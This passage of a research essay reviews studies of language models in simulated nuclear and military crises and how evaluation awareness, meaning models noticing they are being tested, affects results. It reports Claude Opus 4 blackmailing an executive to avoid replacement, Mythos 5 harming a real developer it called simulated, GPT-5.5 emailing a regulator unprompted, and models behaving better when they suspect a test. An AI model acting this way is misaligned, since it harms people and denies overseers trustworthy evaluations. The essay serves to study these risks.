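Two of the three scenarios also draw on real events (the third, "neutral" scenario has no opening event). In the invasion scenario, Orange attacks Purple from the north, east and south, claims to be countering a fascist threat and warns other nations about its nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues cite news reports on Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their inspiration. They based the cyberattack scenario on reports that Chinese hackers had broken into American networks on Guam, but made the suspected attacker Green, not Red. A model that connected this scenario to the Guam reports might therefore treat Green as China, although Red's description fits China much better.

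The models mostly acted similarly whichever nation they controlled, but several chose the most violent actions more often as Blue, Orange, Purple or Red than as Green, Pink or Yellow. These models may have recognized the great powers behind the first four names. However, the prompt also specified how aggressive each nation was and how willing it was to use force, which could have produced the same pattern even if the models recognized none of the countries.

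Rivera and colleagues also ran the neutral scenario without the nations' history, and separately without their goals. Neither change significantly altered the average escalation of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, although removing the goals reduced GPT-3.5's violent and nuclear actions. Because the history contains many of the clues to the nations' identities, this is weak evidence that the models recognizing the nations wasn't the main cause of the escalation. Each version had only ten runs, and the one without the history still included Orange's wish to regain its historic borders.

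### Two superpowers and six smaller states

Payne modeled Alpha and Beta more openly on real states, the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962. Three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, featured in 95% of the games.

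Payne considers the objection that these profiles led the models to imitate the Cold War. Every model played both Alpha and Beta, and each kept its own style on both sides. If a model had taken Alpha for the United States and Beta for the Soviet Union, its behavior should have changed with its side. This check is useful, but it would miss any influence that affects both sides equally, such as a general expectation that superpowers answer threats with threats.

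Payne also argues that the models did things no Cold War analogy would predict, such as reaching all-out nuclear war within four or five turns. None of the real crises ended in nuclear war, so the models weren't repeating one of them from start to finish. But they could still have drawn on other Cold War writing, such as strategists' extensive work on how to fight a nuclear war. Payne suggests that this literature may be one reason the models treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

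In the reasoning that Payne quotes, the models never name a real crisis, country or leader. The closest historical reference is the word "madman", which GPT-5.2 and Gemini both used when discussing the advantages of seeming reckless, a strategy usually associated with Richard Nixon. The models also wrote about "escalation dominance" and the "security dilemma", standard terms in the study of strategy. Some of their language came from Payne's prompts, which mentioned "escalation control", called Alpha an "imperialist power" and described Beta's leader as unpredictable.

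These quotations are a small selection from about 780,000 words of reasoning. Payne has published the full results, so a researcher could search them for "Cuba", "Berlin" or "Khrushchev", but the paper doesn't report such a search. A search that found nothing wouldn't rule out recognition, because a model can recognize a case without naming it.

The six invented nations in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* have a looser connection to real ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played 90 simulations between them, and all three sometimes attacked civilian targets. Llama chose an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The study set its conflicts in three geographic regions to look for regional bias. Varying the region makes sense because it can bring in real-world priors even if every country in it is invented. A model's training data probably includes far more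 about war in some parts of the world than in others.

These three designs differ in how closely the states resemble real ones, but they also use different models, actions and rules, so comparing their results can't show how much the resemblance matters. An evaluator has to change the names within a single scenario to measure that.

### Colors in place of the United States and China

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five models advise the American president in a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In one version of the prompt, colors replaced all explicit references to countries.

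The researchers measured how much a model's advice varies when it receives the same prompt repeatedly. They collected 20 answers and averaged the differences between every possible pair. Their measure, based on BERTScore, compares the meanings of words in context and gives 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. In their tests, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, while changing a text's meaning produced 0.37. They treated 0.25 or more as a sign of some difference in meaning.

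All five models exceeded that level with both real names and colors, and for most of them the colors made no significant difference. The exceptions came after a follow-up event in which an American ship misfires and causes Chinese casualties. Using colors significantly changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's inconsistency both when China called for calm and when it sought more control over Taiwan, but changed GPT-4o mini's only when China called for calm. With real names, Claude's advice varied less when China sought more control than when it called for calm, and using colors reversed this.

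Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the models' biases about countries don't affect how inconsistent their decisions are. This doesn't mean that the decisions stayed the same, because the score compares answers only with other answers to the same version of the prompt. Suppose a model gives the following advice (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Recommends talks | Recommends a blockade | Pairs of answers that disagree |
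|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | 15 | 5 | 75 of 190 (39%) |
| Colors | 5 | 15 | 75 of 190 (39%) |

The model is equally inconsistent in both versions, but changing the names reversed its usual advice. To detect this, the researchers would have to compare answers across the two versions. If they paired each real-name answer with each color answer, 250 of the 400 pairs, or 62.5%, would disagree. That is well above the 39% of pairs that disagree within each version, so the names must have changed the advice.

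Shrivastava and colleagues have released their data, so someone could make this comparison with the existing answers. Anyone making it would first have to hide the names of countries and colors in the answers, or the score would count "China" and "Red" as a difference in advice. If the advice were the same, the models might have recognized the crisis, because a navy confronting a rival's maritime militia near a disputed territory suggests Taiwan even without the names.

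### The same scenario for nine nuclear powers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) kept the scenario fixed and changed the country the model advised. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios for an unnamed "Actor A", sometimes facing an "Actor B". They drew at least partly on research about real crises and disputes, but removed anything that tied a scenario to a particular case. They also left out present-day alliances so that different countries could fit the same scenario.

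The researchers then filled in the names of real states and asked each of eight models every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, Actor A could be any of the nine nuclear-armed states. The model chose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear weapons.

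On average, the models chose one of the two nuclear options in 31.1% of responses when advising North Korea, 19.9% when advising Pakistan and about 10% when advising the United States. Nearly all of these were threats, since no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its responses. Some prompts also stated that the situation threatened the country's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions increased the rate of nuclear choices by at most 8.3 percentage points, a smaller effect than changing the country had.

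Only the country's name changed in the scenario, so the name must have brought in information or associations from training. Replacing North Korea with an invented state would remove that influence.

Jensen and colleagues don't call these differences bias. Some states have nuclear doctrines that a good adviser would take into account. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a small set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

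Doctrine alone doesn't explain the ranking, though. The United States has made no such promise, yet the models chose nuclear options less often for it than for China. They may have reasoned that a country with very strong conventional forces has less need of nuclear threats. Or they may have learned to associate some governments with nuclear threats because news reports often do. The same percentages could therefore reflect either good advice or a stereotype.

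Jensen and colleagues say researchers would need a neutral reference point to call a difference a bias. An unnamed country might seem to provide one, but all the reported results come from prompts that name a real state. The scenarios are public, so another researcher could run them with "Actor A" left in place. If the models chose nuclear options about 10% of the time, they would be treating an unnamed nuclear power much like the United States, whereas a rate of about 20% would be more like their treatment of Pakistan.

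Even this version wouldn't be fully neutral. A model may imagine a particular country behind "Actor A", as some survey respondents do when a question leaves the country unnamed. It may also give poorer advice because it doesn't know Actor A's doctrine or the size of its army. Adding those facts without the name would help to separate the effect of useful information from that of a stereotype. If a model chooses nuclear options much less often for an Actor A with North Korea's forces and doctrine than for North Korea itself, the name is affecting its choices beyond what those facts explain.

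CFPD, an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others (2025), tested models on 400 hypothetical situations involving escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models' advice again depended on which country was acting. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) criticize CFPD for lacking an unbiased reference point. They base their own mainly on real UN Security Council votes, but they keep the countries' names, so their study doesn't test the effect of renaming them.

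The nuclear benchmark also shows why an evaluator needs many runs to measure the effect of a name. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An evaluator who ran a scenario once with real names and once with invented ones could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the names.

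### Competing explanations of escalation

Researchers have suggested that models escalate because of their training text, a disposition that varies between models, or the game's setup. More than one of these explanations could be true.

Rivera and colleagues hypothesize that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models may have absorbed this emphasis. They say this still needs testing. Training text did appear in one of their simulations, when GPT-4-Base produced the opening text of *Star Wars* instead of private reasoning about the situation. Even after recalling this war story, the model chose a defense agreement and peace negotiations.

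Models behaved very differently in the same game, which supports the idea of a disposition. In one of Payne's scenarios, where allies are watching whether each side backs down, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Claude and Gemini went as far as threatening major cities there. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards answers people prefer, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

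Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4-Base seems more direct, since the base version lacks that stage of training. In the neutral scenario, 7.1% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, while GPT-4 took no nuclear actions. But two of the 27 available actions were nuclear, so choosing at random would give about 7.4%, and GPT-4-Base may have been more erratic than aggressive.

A model's disposition also seems to depend on the subject, so a model that seems cautious in one kind of scenario may not be cautious in general. In the nuclear benchmark, Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

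The rules of Payne's game favor escalation. After each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. The models didn't receive the numbers behind this rule, but they received the outcome of every turn and could learn from it. A threat to destroy cities also gains much less territory before either side has used a nuclear weapon than afterward.

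This may help explain a result that Payne finds puzzling. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that they believed any concession would ruin their reputation. But a model that made a concession while the other side attacked would also have lost territory. Some of the briefings also discouraged concessions. In the scenario about allies, the model read that its allies would defect if it appeared weak.

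Another briefing told each side that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In this scenario, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, the only time any model did so in the tournament. Claude received the same briefing but doubted the intelligence and opened by returning its forces to their original positions. The briefing made nuclear war more likely, but the result still depended on the model.

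GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. Payne concludes that time pressure can overcome restraint learned in training. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, including the expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that this makes it impossible to fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

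Besides their Napoleonic games, League and Dawson ran a small test with nuclear games, in which models escalated when given an explicit objective. This suggests that a model may escalate because the prompt gives it something to win rather than because it is generally inclined to. Consistent with this, GPT-3.5 took fewer violent actions when Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals. But League and Dawson's test is too small to settle the question, and removing the goals had no clear effect on GPT-4 or Claude 2.

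Changing the names can't distinguish between these explanations. The table shows what each one predicts about the amount of escalation if it is the only cause.

| Change to the test | Training text | Model's disposition | Game design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace real names with invented ones | Less if the names were the cue, otherwise no change | No change | No change |
| Stop rewarding escalation with territory | No change | No change | Less |
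| Use a different model in the same game | Little change if it learned from similar text | More or less, depending on the model | Little change |
| Keep the rules but replace the crisis with an unfamiliar kind of dispute | Less | No change | No change |

If escalation stays the same after renaming, all three explanations remain possible. Training text could still be responsible, because priors about nuclear superpowers in general don't depend on names. If escalation falls, the names mattered, but it's unclear why. Renaming may have removed the cue for a stereotype or for a useful fact about a country's doctrine, or it may have made the scenario easier to recognize as a test.

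An evaluator could separate the effects of names and rules in Payne's game by running four versions, with real or invented names and with or without a territorial reward for escalation. If removing the reward reduces escalation under both sets of names, the game's design is at least partly responsible for the escalation. If invented names reduce escalation under both sets of rules, the model's associations with the real names are contributing to it. If one model escalates in all four versions and another never does, the difference comes from the models themselves.

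## When the model notices that the scenario is invented

An invented name can hide the real case behind a scenario but also reveal that the scenario is made up. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) asks models about nonexistent countries such as Karvistan, a name that sounds invented. Placeholder labels can have the same effect, and so can a case file in which every document matters, since most real files contain a lot of irrelevant paperwork.

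A model that picks up these hints may treat the scenario as a test, a game or a story. Researchers have mostly studied the first possibility, which they call evaluation awareness. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes this from simulation awareness, the recognition that the people and systems in a scenario aren't real. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks nobody can get hurt, and better if it thinks someone is checking its conduct. A crisis between Alpha and Beta could prompt both thoughts at once.

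The kind of test a model suspects also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected an instruction-following test.

### Measuring suspicion

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The study used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and invents the output of every program the tested model runs. It found no sabotage, but this result means less if the models detected that they were being tested.

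The researchers first measured how often a model mentioned, without being prompted to, that it might be in a test. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even a passing mention counted, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

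The second measure was whether a model could identify a test when asked. Souly and colleagues showed the model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. They also put a single transcript in the model's context, as if the model had just taken part, and asked whether the interaction was an evaluation.

To find out what reveals a test to the model, the researchers separated the task, such as changing another model's values, from its environment. The environment is everything around the task, including the user's messages and the output of tools. They collected real sessions in which AISI staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had a model summarize the task in each one. They then ran the same tasks in an improved version of Petri that imitates Claude Code.

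When the tasks were matched, the models could barely tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best, the Opus 4.5 preview, chose correctly 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But the sabotage tasks themselves still looked like tests. Every model tested in this way rated those scenarios as more test-like than real sessions, often because the stakes were so high.

The same would probably be true of the island crisis. An evaluator can make the intelligence reports look authentic, but a model may still doubt that a president would ask it about nuclear missiles. Souly and colleagues point out that such suspicion is harmless if real users give the model the same tasks, because the model would then be suspicious in real use too.

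Models are better at recognizing tests that are less carefully matched to real use. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts substantially better than chance. Souly and colleagues borrowed their single-transcript questions from that study. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model about a transcript doesn't show whether it recognized the test during the original task. The question itself may prompt the model to look for clues it had ignored.

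*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it suspected a test that the results would have been unreliable.

### Suspicion that a model doesn't state

Counting mentions misses any suspicion that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for such suspicion in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained one copy of the model to describe these numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description presumably captures some of what the numbers represent.

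Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness of being tested in 16% of Claude Opus 4.6's transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned a test in any of them. The figure was 26% for a widely used programming benchmark and under 1% for real conversations. The model counted as aware in a transcript if at least one of the descriptions for 50 sampled tokens referred to a test.

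These percentages are useful mainly for comparisons, because the descriptions sometimes include invented details and checking 100 tokens instead of 50 would have produced higher figures. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, as expected.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently even if it doesn't say so. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained two models to add certain optional notes to computer code more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every mention of a test from the models' reasoning, a difference of 7 percentage points remained in one model and 65 points in the other.

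### Blackmail at a fictional company

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), 16 models played Alex, an AI agent that manages email at an invented company. Alex learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to replace Alex later that day. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail would seem the only way to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and in 86% when it faced only the threat of replacement.

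The researchers then told the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asked it to consider which before acting. Over 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and in a real deployment 21.4% of the time. It blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of the runs it considered evaluations and 55.1% of those it considered real.

This comparison is correlational, because the researchers didn't choose which runs the model would call real. Believing that the situation was real may have made blackmail more likely. Or the model may have already been inclined toward blackmail and described the situation in a way that suited its plan. Something else in its reasoning, such as dwelling on the approaching deadline, may also have made the threat seem both real and urgent. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced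 its decision.

Another comparison from the study is closer to an experiment, because the researchers chose when to add the notice. The model blackmailed Kyle in about 80 of the runs that it called real or an evaluation. Even if it also did so in every run where it reached no conclusion, the overall rate with the notice would be 30%, compared with at least 86% without it. The notice may have reduced blackmail by raising suspicion, but it also told the model to stop and think, which could have the same effect by itself.

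Newer models may be suspicious without prompting. In one run of a version of this scenario by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

### Does noticing change what the model does?

To test whether a model's suspicion affects its behavior, researchers have to change the suspicion directly. They can do this by steering, which adds or subtracts patterns in the model's activations as it runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, describes an example from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed activation patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

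Steering doesn't always push behavior in that direction. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that models may comply with harmful requests more readily when the requests seem to have no real consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes their results as varying in size and direction from model to model.

Steering can also change more than suspicion. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried several patterns on the open model Kimi-K2.5. A pattern based on the difference between fiction and reality changed awareness and harmfulness together. Another pattern reduced harm whether it raised or lowered awareness, so suspicion can't be the whole explanation.

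Sometimes a model's stated belief changes without a change in its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues investigated an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a security test, took harmful action against a real software developer whom it described as a simulated persona. They replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the developer was a real outsider. With more of this information, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person. But it continued in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces.

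The incident also shows that a model can mistake reality for fiction. Mythos 5 cited ordinary details, such as a profile that invited contributions, as signs that the exercise's designers had planted the developer. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was reasoning toward whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They recommend taking misbehavior seriously even when a model has called its surroundings simulated, since the model may also misbehave in real use.

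*SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control simulated robots, also reports mixed results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected an evaluation and 39% of its other runs. But in one run, a model that suspected a test considered refusing to pour a liquid, then poured it because it decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to.

### Making the scenario more realistic

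Evaluators have also tried to reduce models' suspicion by changing the scenario. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives scenarios more specific and varied names and places, and moves obvious opportunities for misbehavior later in the conversation. It also adds a classifier that sends implausible messages back for rewriting. On Claude models, the revised scenarios alone lowered evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%.

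Most models misbehaved about as much as before, even though they were less suspicious that the scenario was invented. Several models took less drastic action on their own initiative, apparently because they missed the opportunity. The researchers had surrounded it with so much mundane material that some models never noticed it.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had a second copy of the tested model criticize each simulated message for sounding like a test, and the simulator then rewrote the message. To measure the result, they showed the model a test transcript alongside a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would pick the test transcript half the time.

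| Model | Wins before | Wins after | Concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The rise in three models could reflect less suspicion that they were being tested, but the rewriting also changed what the models faced. Requests became subtler, pressure built more gradually, and there was usually a person the model could consult. GPT-5.5's worst behavior had been drastic action that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic scenarios no longer provoked it. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work that it had refused when they were blunt. Both changes could have happened even if the models were just as suspicious as before.

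Neither experiment isolates the effect of names. Petri 2.0 changed names along with many other details, and no published study seems to have replaced invented names with real ones, changed nothing else, and measured both suspicion and behavior.

### Does the model follow a story?

A fictional setting might also lead a model to continue the plot. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) hypothesizes that models absorb narrative conventions from their training text, including the habit of building conflict toward a climax, and that these conventions shape their answers even outside fiction.

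Anthropic raises a similar concern about its blackmail scenario, which places the affair and the planned replacement close together. It calls this a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's advice that a gun shown early in a play should go off later. The model may use the affair because an affair mentioned in a story usually matters to the plot.

The study's control runs count against the simplest version of this idea, in which the compromising information alone is enough to cue a blackmail plot. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals but left that information in place, no model blackmailed anyone. However, a story also needs a conflict, so the threat may have both completed the plot and given the model a motive.

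The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic explains the blackmail differently, tracing it partly to stories that portray AI systems as deceptive and determined to survive. The Next Web (2026) finds this plausible but questions whether it is complete. If Anthropic is right, the stories gave the model a type-level prior about how an AI behaves when someone threatens to shut it down. That prior could also affect the model's behavior in a real company, whether or not the model thought it was in a story. It would also fit the higher rate of blackmail in runs where Claude Opus 4 said the scenario was real, which is harder to explain if the model was knowingly playing a part.

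*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) asked models to play characters ranging from moral paragons to villains and found that they played the villains worse. Safety training may therefore make models less likely to follow a dark plot, at least when they know they are writing fiction.

An experiment could separate the effect of story conventions from those of game-playing and test recognition, because each would lead the model to respond differently to the same change. The table shows the responses to expect in the blackmail scenario if each one is the main influence.

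| Change | Following a story | Playing a game | Recognizing a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the countdown and scatter the key emails among routine ones | Less blackmail | No change | More blackmail, because there are fewer signs of a test |
| Award points for staying in operation | Little change | More blackmail | Less blackmail if the points look like part of a test |
| Mention a pistol in Kyle's desk that is of no use to Alex | The pistol enters the plot | Alex ignores it | Alex ignores it or calls it planted |

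The evaluator would have to check afterwards that the model had noticed the scattered emails, given what happened in Petri 2.0. No published study seems to have made this comparison. The closest evidence is from games. In League and Dawson's small test, a stated objective appeared to increase escalation.

### Realism against disguise

Realistic detail can make a scenario seem less invented, but it can also help the model identify the real case. For the island crisis, an evaluator might add the range of the missiles, the date of the reconnaissance flight and the text of a letter from Red's leader. Each addition makes the file look less like a classroom exercise and makes the Cuban Missile Crisis easier to recognize. Removing the details hides the case better but leaves an outline that looks like a test.

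The conflict is much weaker when the scenario has no famous original. An evaluator who invents a company can add hundreds of dull emails about parking and expenses without pointing to any real firm. Some mundane details also work for a crisis. A dispute over interpreters' pay or a misfiled fuel report adds realism without pointing to Cuba.

Evaluators have a good argument for accepting the model's suspicion when the answer to the real case is widely known. If a model remembers the outcome of a war, its score is worthless as a measure of forecasting, but a model that merely suspects its forecasting is being tested still has good reason to try its best. Suspicion also does less damage when the evaluator compares two versions of a scenario that look equally artificial, such as the island crisis with and without a treaty. It may shift both results by a similar amount, though a model that has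 stopped taking the stakes seriously might also ignore the treaty.

Evaluators have the strongest reason to accept that a model may recognize the real case when they are testing how it will behave in use. A real ministry would use real names, so if the model dismisses Alpha and Beta as an exercise, its answers may be a poor guide to the advice it would give that ministry. Evaluators can also make recognition less harmful by changing the facts of the case. The suspicion that a scenario is invented is harder to undo, because a notice insisting that the scenario is real would itself look odd.

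Evaluators who want to avoid both risks can imitate actual use instead of inventing a scenario. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness was much closer to its level in real use in simulated deployments than in traditional evaluations. But this method requires records of real use, which evaluators are unlikely to have for nuclear crises.

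Adding detail also has limits. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that suspicion depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. If that holds for crisis simulations, and a model's suspicion comes from being asked about nuclear missiles at all, making the reports look more authentic won't reduce it and will only make Cuba easier to recognize. An evaluator can look for the point where detail stops reducing suspicion by adding it in stages and measuring both suspicion and re-identification at each stage.

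## Models that lack the knowledge in the first place

A model that has never read about the Cuban Missile Crisis can't recognize it, however much realistic detail the evaluator adds. Its advice on the island crisis would therefore show how a model that has read about the real crisis should respond if the disguise were perfect. If the two models respond alike, the disguise has probably worked. If they respond differently, the informed model may still be using its memory of the real crisis, or the models may differ in some unrelated way.

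To approximate an uninformed model, evaluators can test an ordinary model on events after its training cutoff, use a model whose training text stops at a chosen date, or try to remove particular knowledge from a model.

### Events after the cutoff

If an event happens after the training cutoff, the evaluator can test the model directly instead of using a less informed substitute that might be weaker. The training data can't include the outcome or anything written with hindsight. It still includes information about the countries or companies involved, and the model keeps its type-level priors. For a new crisis over Taiwan, for example, the training data would include decades of speculation about how such a crisis might go.

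Wars and nuclear crises are rare, so few of them happen between a model's training cutoff and the day of the test. Those few soon stop being useful, because the next model's training data will include them. The period after the cutoff may also be unusual. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the yield on ten-year US government bonds was above a threshold, it was right for only 5 of the 17 months after its cutoff (29%). Random guessing should get about half right. The low score could be due to chance or to an expectation the model carried over from earlier years. A drop in accuracy after the cutoff can therefore reflect a change in the world as well as a lack of memorized answers.

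### Models whose training text stops at a chosen date

Economists have trained families of models with a different training cutoff for each year, so that a forecast for 2015 can come from a model trained only on text from 2014 or earlier. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such family, ChronoGPT. *DatedGPT* (2026) and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) introduced others.

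Other researchers use much older text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*), and Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM (*A Language Model from 1913*). The sizes in the table are numbers of weights.

| Model or family | Training text ends | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | Each year from 1999 to 2024 | 1.5 billion |
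| DatedGPT | Each year from 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion |
| Kelly and colleagues' models | Each year from 2013 to 2024 | 4 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion |

*NoLBERT* (2025) also sets a starting date. Its training text runs from 1976 to 1995, because a model trained on a whole century of text may confuse old and new meanings. For example, "running a program" meant organizing an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century.

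All these models are far weaker than current commercial ones. Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding look-ahead bias reduces ability very little, but their results are less encouraging. On seven tests of common sense and basic knowledge, their largest 2024 model averaged 58.1%. Google's Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size, averaged 69.2%, and a version of Gemma a quarter as large averaged 58.5%. A 2024 cutoff excludes too little knowledge of later events to explain the gap, which Kelly and colleagues attribute mostly to the scale of training. An evaluator who compared their model with Gemma would mainly be measuring the difference in training scale.

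Another problem for historical models is that their text comes from scanned paper. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

To separate low ability from missing knowledge, talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computing. Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that made no sense from the perspective of 1930 roughly halved the gap, so about half of what looked like lower ability was missing knowledge of the modern world.

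The wording of a test can distort the comparison too. Luo and colleagues took questions about everyday activities such as cooking and fishing and rewrote them in older prose. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. A crisis scenario in modern English would put a historical model at a similar disadvantage.

### Later knowledge that leaks in

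A cutoff keeps out later knowledge only if the documents are dated correctly. Talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although its training text should end in 1930. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had catalogued under the year of their first issue.

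Measured leakage is low. TypewriterLM showed knowledge of at most 0.6% of the post-cutoff events that Luo and colleagues asked about. But the same version of the model gave the correct year and a correct account for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, so its failure on later events is weak evidence that they were absent from its training data. The same caution applies to *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025). None of the models in that paper could name a US president elected after its cutoff, but the models also missed some earlier presidents.

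Teaching a historical model to hold a conversation can introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers during this stage, and an earlier version of talkie emerged from it speaking in the style of online lists. In a behavior test, this matters more than a stray modern fact, because the grader may pass on modern ideas about how an adviser should behave. Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach, building TypewriterLM's example answers from texts published before 1914 and allowing only words from the source text and a short list of common function words.

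### What the comparisons have found

No published study seems to have compared a date-limited model with a modern model that reads masked text, the comparison that would be most useful to evaluators of disguised scenarios. Existing comparisons use real names or undisguised period text.

In the second ChronoGPT paper, He and colleagues had models trade on news headlines and measured success by the Sharpe ratio, the average return relative to its volatility. The date-limited model scored 0.95 and the better of the ordinary models scored 1.76, so at least 54% of the apparent ability to predict returns did not depend on knowledge of the future. The rest could be look-ahead bias, but the ordinary models had also trained on far more text, and He and colleagues acknowledge that both probably contribute to the gap.

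Kelly and colleagues made a fairer comparison. Their yearly models are successive stages of one training run, so they compared each year's model with the final version, whose training data covered the whole test period. Portfolios based on the two had similar Sharpe ratios. The final version had more training as well as knowledge of the future, but neither seems to have helped much. This is good evidence that look-ahead bias was small in that task, where a separate statistical model turned the language model's internal representation of the news into trades. It doesn't show that the bias is small when a model states its own forecast.

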